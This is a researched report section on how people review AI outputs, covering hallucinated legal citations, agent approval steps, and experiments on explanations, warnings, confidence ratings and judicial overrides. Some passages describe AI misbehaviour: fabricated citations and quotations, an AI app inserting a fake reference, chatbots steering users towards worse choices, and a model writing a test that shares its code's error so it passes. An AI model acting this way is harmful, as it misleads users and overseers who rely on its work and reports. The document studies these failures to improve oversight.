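The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) explains that the true number is higher because many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges do not mention all those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. Nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI, so the count cannot give an error rate. Charlotin does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

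The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models. The fall may be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and late November, but Robert gives only 117 for the fourth quarter so far, which suggests that some of the additions were older decisions and that the third-quarter figure may still rise. Courts may also be catching a smaller share of the errors if more errors now involve real cases, because a clerk can expose a fake case in seconds but has to read a real one to find that a brief has misdescribed it.

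UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports an analysis in which the newest models almost never cited papers that did not exist. Yet an audit in *The Lancet* checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 that matched no title in four large databases. The rate of such references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The two findings are compatible because papers appear months after they are written and many authors use older models.

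CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that an AI app inserted a fake citation into a paper that Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, was using it to polish. The citation passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. Operators should therefore do their last check of sources after the last automated edit, even if that edit was only meant to improve the wording.

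### When another model does the checking

Feldman claimed that the AI programs he used for checking had introduced the false citations. Failla did not believe him, but either way, 14 fake cases remained in the brief after three rounds of review.

A second model that never opens the source is a weak check, because it can judge only whether a claim looks plausible, and hallucinations usually do. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found made-up quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

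Several rounds of review help less than they seem to if the models make similar mistakes. Suppose a brief contains 20 errors and each round catches 60% of them. If every error had the same 60% chance of being caught in each round, three rounds would leave about one. But suppose ten errors are so obvious that every model catches them, and the other ten are so plausible that each round catches only 20% of those remaining. The first round still catches 60% of all the errors, but three rounds leave about five. Models trained on much of the same text are likely to miss the same plausible errors. The analysis in UA.News found that newer models favour their own writing more strongly than older ones did, so a model may also judge its own draft too leniently.

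A model may fail to use evidence it has been given. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to look for security holes in short pieces of code and gave them notes that appeared to come from another program. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, while others falsely warned that an existing check was missing. The models could have tested either kind of note by reading the code.

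False assurances reduced the share of real holes that models found by up to 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, because a warning often led the model to look for the safety check and find it. The effect of false assurances resembles the omission errors described earlier, in which people stopped looking because an aid had raised no alarm.

Telling the models to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help. It worked better to have a model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show the auditing model which notes were wrong. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been chance.

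To check a legal brief, ordinary software could fetch each cited judgment, and a model could point to the passage that supports the claim. The lawyer could then read that passage in a minute or two. If the model only returns the word "supported", the lawyer has nothing to compare with the claim. The software must copy the quotation from the fetched document, because a model that generates the quotation may invent it.

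### Models that guess when they do not know

The choice of model affects how many errors there are to find. A model that lacks an answer can output "I don't know" or a guess, and a wrong guess may read as smoothly as a correct answer.

Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 30, the first answers 18 wrongly and the second answers one wrongly, and both decline to answer the rest. About 20% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with under 2% of the second's. An operator using the first model has far more errors to correct, but it is unsafe to leave important claims from either model unchecked.

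### What does each check cost?

If a lookup takes 30 seconds, a lawyer can confirm in half an hour whether 60 cited cases exist. Reading the relevant parts might take ten minutes per case, or ten hours in total. Software can speed up the first check. The non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers a free lookup for single citations and a tool that compares a whole brief with more than 18 million citations.

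A lawyer short of time may check only a sample. Ten citations chosen at random from Feldman's 60 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the 14 fakes. If only one of the 60 had been fake, the chance would have been 17%. Sampling can therefore reveal that a document is unreliable, but a sample with no fakes is weak evidence that the whole document is sound. If the sample contains even one fake, the lawyer should check everything.

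| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a citation | The source exists | Whether it supports the claim | Seconds |
| Reading the cited passage | The source supports the claim | Later changes, and omissions | Minutes for each claim |
| Running tests on code | The code works in the situations tested | Every other situation | Low, once someone has written the tests |
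| Checking a proof in Lean | The proof is valid for the statement as written | Whether that is the intended statement | Low, once a formal proof exists |
| Judging a summary without the original | The summary is clear and consistent | Whether it is true or complete | Minutes, for very little assurance |

The most complete check in the table is for mathematical proofs. A person or a model can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a computer language precise enough for a program to verify every step. A reader then doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof or follow thousands of lines of argument.

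But someone who understands the original question still has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. A model could prove a statement that is true only because of this convention, and Lean would correctly accept the proof, although the statement is not what the mathematician meant. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion can be proved from them. Reading the statement and definitions is much less work than checking the proof.

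Tests on code have a similar weakness. Suppose a shop wants a 10% discount on orders over £100. A model writes code that also gives the discount on orders of exactly £100, then writes a test that passes only if the code does this. The code passes because the test contains the same mistake. Someone who knows the shop's rule should write at least the most important tests, preferably before seeing the code.

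### More code, less time to review it

Software teams usually have a second developer read a change before it goes into the product. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, by Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), gathers research on how AI has affected this work. Coding assistants speed up individual tasks by more than 50%, but changes written by AI need more rounds of review than those written by people. Reviewers who use AI find additional minor problems, but no additional serious ones. Kamalı and colleagues think the tools may draw attention to the easier problems.

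Suppose a reviewer has five hours a week for 20 changes, or 15 minutes each. If the team starts producing 40 changes a week and each needs one and a half rounds of review on average, the reviewer has to fit 60 reviews into the same five hours, or five minutes each. An organisation that measures only how quickly its developers write code will not notice that each review now gets less time.

An operator can hire more reviewers, accept fewer changes or review some changes less closely. If it reviews some less closely, automated tests can cover low-risk changes, such as a button's colour, while people concentrate on code that handles payments, passwords or data deletion. Reviewers should also read an important change before they see a model's comments on it. One older study described by Kamalı and colleagues found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone and few in the meeting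 that followed.

### Approving what an agent proposes to do

An agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task in steps, such as searching files, running commands and sending emails. Many agents can pause for a person's approval before taking a step. A person can correct a mistake in a draft later, but may be unable to restore a deleted file or recall a sent email.

The operator should see exactly what a proposed action will do, because the agent's description of it is also generated text and may be wrong. If an agent asks to "clean up temporary files", the operator needs the list of files, which might include last year's invoices. For an email, they need the final wording, the recipients and the attachments. They should also check whether the action is necessary for the task and whether it can be undone.

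Few people will do this a hundred times a day. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 would cause serious harm. The operator would see a harmful request about once every ten days. Like the people in the visual search experiment described earlier, an operator who rarely finds anything is likely to look less carefully. At ten seconds per request, the operator would spend about 17 minutes a day on approvals and might catch very few of the harmful requests.

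Asking for approval less often would be better. The agent could work freely on a copy of the data, with no access to the outside world, and request approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people. If this left five requests a day and they included all the harmful ones, one in 50 would be harmful. The operator could then spend more than three minutes on each request without spending more time in total.

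This works only if the organisation sorts the actions correctly, and some are harmful only in combination. An agent might read a customer list, save it to a shared folder and then make the folder public. Each step could look routine on its own, so a request for approval should show the steps that led to it. The organisation can also limit the agent's permissions. If the agent's account cannot change who has access to a folder, the customer list stays private even if a tired operator approves the request.

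## Which aids and what training help people catch errors?

Besides limiting what an agent can do, an organisation can try to make its reviewers better at catching errors, mainly through explanations, forced pauses, confidence ratings, warnings, training and second readers. To judge any of these, it needs to measure both how often reviewers reject wrong outputs and how often they accept right ones. If an aid raises the first rate but lowers the second, it may only have made reviewers more suspicious of every output.

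Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested 400 people on hard logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants answered, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers made half of the advice wrong. One group saw the words the model had been least sure of highlighted in red or pink. When the advice differed from their own answer, this group rejected wrong advice 62% of the time, compared with 44% for people who saw no highlighting. But they accepted right advice only 52% of the time, compared with 66%, although this second difference could be due to chance.

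Whether that is an improvement depends on the model. With *q* for the share of disagreements in which the model is right:

**Share of good choices = q × share of right advice accepted + (1 − q) × share of wrong advice rejected**

If the model is right in half of the disagreements, highlighting raises the share of good choices from 55% to 57%. If it is right in 80% of them, highlighting lowers the share from about 62% to 54%. These figures are only a guide, because people might treat a better model differently. But they show how an aid can help in an experiment where much of the advice is wrong, then do harm at work if the model is right more often there.

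### Explanations

An explanation gives some of the reasons for an output, for example by highlighting the words that led a model to label a review as positive. Explanations can change how much people rely on a model without improving their decisions, even though one might expect an explanation to help people spot bad reasoning. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) takes this finding from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues.

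In that study, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, with about 100 people in each group. People working alone were right 82% of the time, and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. The explanation improved their accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, probably because explanations are persuasive in both cases. The same happened with law school questions. With book reviews, though, explanations helped people catch the model's mistakes.

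Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, suggest that results like these are often disappointing because people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people. In most of the experiments, participants had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated model suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the model's route drawn on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the model was wrong.

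In small and medium mazes, which were fairly easy to solve, the drawn route made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often overall, so they had not merely become more suspicious. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation because they took so much effort to follow. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

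Few explanations make errors as easy to spot as a route through a maze, where anyone who sees the route cross a wall knows the answer is wrong. A list of the factors behind a family's risk score may reveal a wrong input, such as an allegation against a parent who has moved out, but it cannot show whether the forecast is right. A passage copied from a court judgment is more helpful, because a lawyer can read it and see whether it supports the claim.

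Other research also suggests that explanations do not generally help. An analysis of more than 300 results, quoted in Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, found that on average neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and models performed together. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a model more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

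Explanations can also lead people to reject outputs for the wrong reasons. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a model when its explanation highlighted gender instead of task-relevant factors. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. An employer that counted overrides as a sign of careful review would have wrongly concluded that the explanations were helping.

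### Judging first and other forced pauses

A forced pause delays the output or makes the operator do something before accepting it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people who might otherwise act on a first impression.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested forced pauses on 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated model suggested a replacement but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait for it, ask for it or give their own answer first. A third group had no model.

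| | No model | Suggestion shown at once | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The pauses undid less than half of the damage from wrong suggestions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. By a rough calculation from the table, accuracy when the model was right fell from about 72% without a pause to about 67% with one. This suggests that people became more willing to reject both right and wrong suggestions. The loss on the many right suggestions roughly cancelled out the gain on the few wrong ones.

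People also dislike forced pauses. Participants rated the systems that used them as more complex. Participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. An organisation that lets its staff choose the software they like most may therefore end up with a version that misleads them more often.

Adding friction does not necessarily improve decisions. In another part of the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people estimated how many beans were in a jar, saw GPT-4o's advice and estimated again. For one group, the advice left out the final number, so participants had to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves. They ignored unhelpful advice 43% of the time, compared with 15% for people who saw the number, but they used helpful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took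 to make their first estimate. Everyone in the experiment had already made an estimate without help, so these results show the effect of adding friction after people have made their own judgment.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a gentler method, showing people only part of an explanation so they had to work out the rest. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, though according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), full explanations reduced it more.

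*AI Watchdog* reports its own experiment, in which 150 people talked to chatbots that tried to steer them towards bad choices, such as a hotel with a higher price and a lower rating. Without help, people followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed the recommendations 63.0% of the time, which was not clearly better than no help. With only about 30 people in each group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could be chance, but the experiment gives no reason to think that requiring a reply makes a good warning more effective.

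Making a judgement before seeing the model's output also has weaknesses. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more likely to accept a model's recommendation when it matched their own judgement. If the psychologist and the model make the same mistake, judging first can leave the psychologist more confident in it. Huang and colleagues add that people can anchor on their first judgement, and that mandatory checks can become a formality. They propose that accountants record their own estimate before seeing a model's, but have not tested whether this improves the final judgement.

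People also find it hard to form their own judgment first when suggestions arrive throughout the work. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. The assistant raised the share of cases in which one of the doctor's three diagnoses was right from 62% to 75%, and lengthened consultations by about 11%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

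When the assistant's leading diagnosis was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% of the time if they could not. The difference could be due to chance. The 39% rate shows that the doctors would probably have made many of these errors without the assistant.

Another option is to show the evidence before the answer. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for food scientists, using a database of facts drawn from more than 155,000 papers. Six researchers who tried it examined the evidence before revealing the answer, and traced some mismatches back to the step that had gone wrong. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the system helped them catch more errors. The study also showed that users cannot notice a missing fact if the system did not retrieve it and they did not already know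 it.

### Confidence ratings, and what happens when they are wrong

If a confidence rating is accurate, operators can use it to accept most correct outputs quickly and spend their time on the doubtful ones.

The best recent evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial by Qazi's group. The 72 physicians had already been trained to use language models. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in half of the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, a numerical rating of the recommendation and a traffic-light symbol. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or large.

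The ratings came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. According to the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The screen still showed a safety warning when the light was green.

The trial does not show which part of the display helped. The 7.6-point gain combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it does not show how many more errors the physicians caught. Since half of the recommendations were sound, the gain suggests that the physicians did more than reject every recommendation.

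A rating can also be wrong. Suppose a physician catches 40% of wrong recommendations when there is no light. With the light, the physician catches 70% of the wrong recommendations marked red but only 10% of the rest, because the absence of red is reassuring. If the light turns red for eight out of ten wrong recommendations, the physician catches about six of them instead of four. If it turns red for only four, the physician catches between three and four, slightly fewer than with no light. With these invented numbers, the light helps only if it turns red for more than half of the wrong recommendations.

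Red lights can also be wrong, and if most of them are, physicians will reject good recommendations or learn to ignore the colour. A hospital should therefore test a rating on its own cases and count both kinds of error.

Such ratings may work less well in ordinary use than they did in the trial. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, but the researchers had planted the errors, so it was not rating its own mistakes. In a real hospital, it might give high ratings to many of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, because the same model would have produced them. An average can also hide disagreement. If two models rate a recommendation at 95% and the third at 50%, the average is 80%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 75%, the light would be orange, and the physician would not know that one model's rating was only 50%. Showing all three ratings would make the disagreement visible.

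The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested had a more basic flaw. It marked words that the model had chosen with low confidence, but confidence can be low when a true statement could be phrased in several ways, and high when the statement is false. The highlighting was the only one of their three aids that made people rate the advice as less accurate, and it did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

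### Warnings, training and practice

A warning is the easiest remedy to provide, and its wording and timing seem to matter. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose suitable job applicants using a dashboard that made recommendations. They gave one group general information about the system, told another that the system could make errors, and reminded a third that they were responsible for the decision.

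People who were warned about possible errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly. The reminder about responsibility did not have this effect. People who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, but this correlation may arise because careful people are better at choosing. The group warned about errors thought they had made better decisions, which is weak evidence that they had.

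This result matters for policy because many rules rely on telling operators that they remain responsible. This may settle who is to blame, but operators still don't know which errors to look for. A recruiter who is told that the system often overlooks foreign qualifications would at least know what to check first.

Bo and colleagues found that even a general warning can help. One group saw a sentence under every piece of advice reminding them to verify it because the model might lack information about their situation. On law school questions, this reminder raised the rejection of wrong advice from 44% to 56% and the acceptance of right advice from 66% to 71%. It was the only one of the three aids tested that clearly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and it took almost no extra time. It did not clearly improve that ability when people estimated beans. The experiment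 lasted about ten minutes, and someone who sees the same sentence every day for a year will probably stop reading it.

Warnings may also work better during a conversation than before it. In *AI Watchdog*, people followed 72% of the steered recommendations with no help, about 60% after only a briefing beforehand, and 54% with a warning during the conversation. The briefing's effect could be due to chance. The software that triggered the warnings was right only about 80% of the time, so an imperfect warning can still help. But the results cover only recommendations meant to mislead, so they do not show whether warned people would also have rejected good ones.

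Training can go beyond warning people about errors by letting them practise on known failures. The life-support studies described earlier support this approach, since people who had seen the aid fail checked it more. However, more checking does not guarantee that people catch more errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had received general instruction still accepted some planted errors.

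A good exercise might give staff 20 old cases from their own work, including five in which the model was wrong. They would decide each case, then learn the right answer and which evidence would have exposed any error. The trainer should tell them how often the model is wrong in practice. Otherwise, people who have just seen it fail in a quarter of cases may reject too many correct outputs when they return to work. The practice cases should include the kinds of mistakes the model typically makes. Colorado's caseworkers, for example, learned in training about the case of a child with no history but a clear allegation of abuse.

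The exercise mainly requires staff time and the work of finding cases with known answers. It also needs updating whenever the provider changes the model, because practice on old mistakes can leave staff unprepared for new ones.

### When is a second reader independent?

Adding a second reviewer can double the cost of review, and it brings little benefit if the same thing misleads both people, as with the two-officer check on face matches. Reviewers who never speak to each other can still be misled by the same question, such as "The system found no tumour on this scan. Do you agree?" In Skitka's cockpit experiment, adding a co-pilot did not significantly reduce errors.

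Suppose a radiologist working without software misses 20% of tumours. The software marks 80% of tumours, and a radiologist using it misses 10% of the marked ones and 40% of the unmarked ones. Two radiologists read every scan, either can report a tumour, and their mistakes are unrelated except through the software.

| Who sees the software's output | Tumours both miss, of the 80 marked | Tumours both miss, of the 20 not marked | Total |
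|---|---|---|---|
| Both radiologists | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Only one | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Neither | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

In this invented example, hiding the output from one reader can keep most of the software's benefit and limit the damage when it fails. The advantage depends on how often the software fails. If it missed only ten tumours, the total would be almost the same whether one radiologist or both saw the output. Real readers also find the same scans difficult, so a hospital should expect more misses than the table suggests. And because either reader can report a tumour, there will be more false alarms to resolve.

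As with the two officers, neither reader should know the other's verdict before deciding. Where possible, at least one should also work from the original evidence, because two caseworkers who read the same inaccurate summary of a family's history can make the same mistake even if neither has seen a score.

The same applies when models act as second readers. The three models in the trial by Qazi's group came from different companies, so they are less likely to share every weakness. But if the written case given to all three leaves out a drug the patient takes, none of them can detect a dangerous interaction with it, whereas a nurse who asks the patient what they are taking could.

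| Remedy | Effect in experiments | When it is worth using |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Mixed; they can make wrong outputs more persuasive | When they make an error quick to see, as with a source passage or a route on a map |
| Forced pauses | People follow fewer wrong outputs but may reject more right ones; users find them more complex | When a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one |
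| Confidence ratings | Diagnostic reasoning 7.6 points better in one trial; little average benefit elsewhere | When tests on local cases show that low ratings pick out most errors |
| Warnings about errors | More checking, and in one task better discrimination between right and wrong advice | When they are specific and arrive at the moment of decision |
| Reminders of responsibility | No increase in checking in the hiring experiment | For making clear who is accountable, alongside another remedy |
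| Practice on known failures | People who have seen failures check more; the effect on errors caught is less clear | When the cases resemble the model's current mistakes and staff know its real error rate |
| Second readers | Little gain if the same output sways both | When the stakes justify the cost and at least one reader works without the output |

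## Does human review improve on the model's own decision?

A reviewer who catches many of a model's errors can still make decisions less accurate overall by overturning correct outputs. To test for this, researchers compare the accuracy of a person alone, a model alone, and a person who sees the model's output before deciding.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested all three. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The gap was −0.23 on a scale called Hedges' g, which puts experiments that measured performance in different ways on a common footing:

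**Hedges' g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better party alone) / standard deviation of the scores**

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If test scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would mean that the combination scored 2.3 points lower than the better party alone, ignoring the small correction that g includes for small samples. The 95% confidence interval for g runs from −0.39 to −0.07.

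People with a model's help did much better than people without it, by 0.64 on the same scale. So a supplier can truthfully say that its tool makes doctors more accurate, even if the tool alone would be more accurate than doctors using it.

The result also depends on whether people or the model are better at the task. When people alone outperformed the model, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the model outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One research team found both patterns with the same experimental design. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with a model that was right 73% of the time. With photographs of birds, the model was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging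 when to trust the model, though they did not test this.

In most of the experiments, people chose between fixed options. In the few where they created something, such as a text or an image, people and the model together did slightly better than either alone, but that gain could be due to chance.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. If the pattern still holds, review now lowers accuracy on more tasks than it did then, because the model is more often more accurate than the reviewer. But the analysis left out tasks that a person or a model cannot do alone, and working together may help most on those.

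### Learning when to trust a model

The combinations may have performed poorly partly because participants had little chance to learn when to trust a model. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the analysis and found that only ten had told any participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

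The combination tended to do worse than the better party alone without this feedback (−0.17) and slightly better with it (+0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when participants also saw explanations of the model's outputs. In that case, the combination did worse by 0.31 without feedback and better by 0.30 with it, but the second figure comes from only 24 results and the true effect could be zero. Explanations may be useful mainly to people who have learned what the model's bad explanations look like.

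None of the studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the difference could come from the tasks. Feedback is also hard to supply in many jobs. A judge, for example, never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### When does an override help?

An override makes a decision more accurate only if the operator has information or judgement that the model lacks and knows when to use it. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had such information.

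Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, distinguish the useful information a person adds from the noise. A judge may notice a gang tattoo or signs of remorse that are missing from the data, but may also be tired, or react to a defendant's manner when it has little to do with risk. In a bail study they describe, a model trained to imitate judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

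For a yes-or-no decision, the effect of review is:

**Change in accuracy = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those the operator corrects) − (share that are right × share of those the operator overturns)**

Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 wrong outputs and overturns 90 of the 900 right ones. The reviewer catches most of the errors, but accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. To break even, the reviewer would have to be nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to overturn a right one. If the model were wrong only 1% of the time, the reviewer would have to be 99 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to overturn a right one.

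Under-reliance therefore does more harm as models improve. It is also easy to overlook, because few people investigate an override that replaced a right answer with a wrong one, whereas a wrongful arrest after a false match may end up in court. Planted-error experiments, in which the model is often wrong, understate this harm.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a tool called the Public Safety Assessment improves this decision. The tool uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of 1,891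 cases.

The researchers could not know what people who got cash bail would have done if the judge had released them on a signature. But cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a recommendation, so about the same number of people in each half would have stayed out of trouble if released. If the judge released 20 more of these people in one half than in the other, the judge must have demanded bail unnecessarily from 20 fewer in that half.

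Seeing the recommendation changed some of the judge's decisions but did not make them more accurate. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 25% when the judge had, and mistakes were equally common. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also too harsh.

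Whether the judge or the tool does better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data clearly show the judge doing better only if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then misses a hearing. For violent crime, they clearly show the judge doing better even if unnecessary bail is only about a third as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent offence. The data never clearly show the tool doing better. These are interim results from one county, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial.

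Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city got worse results by overriding the algorithm than they would have by following it. The comparison assumed that the algorithm released the same share of defendants as each judge did. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the share of defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The law there lets bail judges consider only this risk, so they cannot justify the extra misconduct by citing some other aim.

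The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to race and other demographic factors. The less accurate judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, and became harsher on low-risk defendants after hearing that somebody else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The two groups did not differ in years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the study covered only 62 judges, so the better group had about six members.

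The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The Dane County comparison included the effect of the tool's harsh threshold for recommending bail. Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by holding the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. A tool can rank people well and still recommend jail or bail too often. A court with such a tool should first change the threshold, because asking judges to correct it case by case also gives them more chances to overturn good rankings.

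Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges and find no sign that judges over-rely on them. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. When judges there departed from its advice, Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences, so overrides can introduce bias as well as correct it.

### What doctors add, and what they miss

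Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual references. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

This looks like under-reliance, but the trial does not establish that. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4, but the physicians asked their own questions, so some may never have seen the answer that would have scored 92%. Sánchez points out that nobody tested this explanation or the alternatives, such as physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

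Physicians change their minds when they see good advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians answered four questions about a patient with chest pain, then could revise their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice or asking GPT-4 questions. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when a white man played the patient and from 63% to 80% when a Black woman did. The experiment used only one case, which most physicians initially got wrong.

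GPT-4 also helped physicians make treatment decisions in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 participants. But Goh and colleagues report that physicians using GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone.

GPT-4 scored 92% after clinicians had chosen and summarised the relevant facts. On a ward, that job involves talking to the patient, examining them and deciding which tests to order, so the score does not mean that GPT-4 could have replaced the physicians.

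A model can also help by identifying which patients need a doctor's attention. Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, ran a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. The model analyzed hospital patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and alerted physicians to patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with alerts had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. HCPLive (2024) reports that the benefit was mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, who received more intensive care when their physicians got the alerts.

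The model gave physicians a reason to examine someone, and they then did the examination and treatment themselves, without having to approve or reject a diagnosis. The trial shows that the model helped physicians, but it does not show whether physicians improved on the model, because it could not include a group that the model managed alone.

Such warnings do not always save lives. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a randomised trial of a model for detecting hearts that pump weakly, death rates were similar with the model (4.3%) and without it (4.5%). In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools for clinicians and concluded that the benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do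 about it as on the model's accuracy.

### Sending only some cases to people

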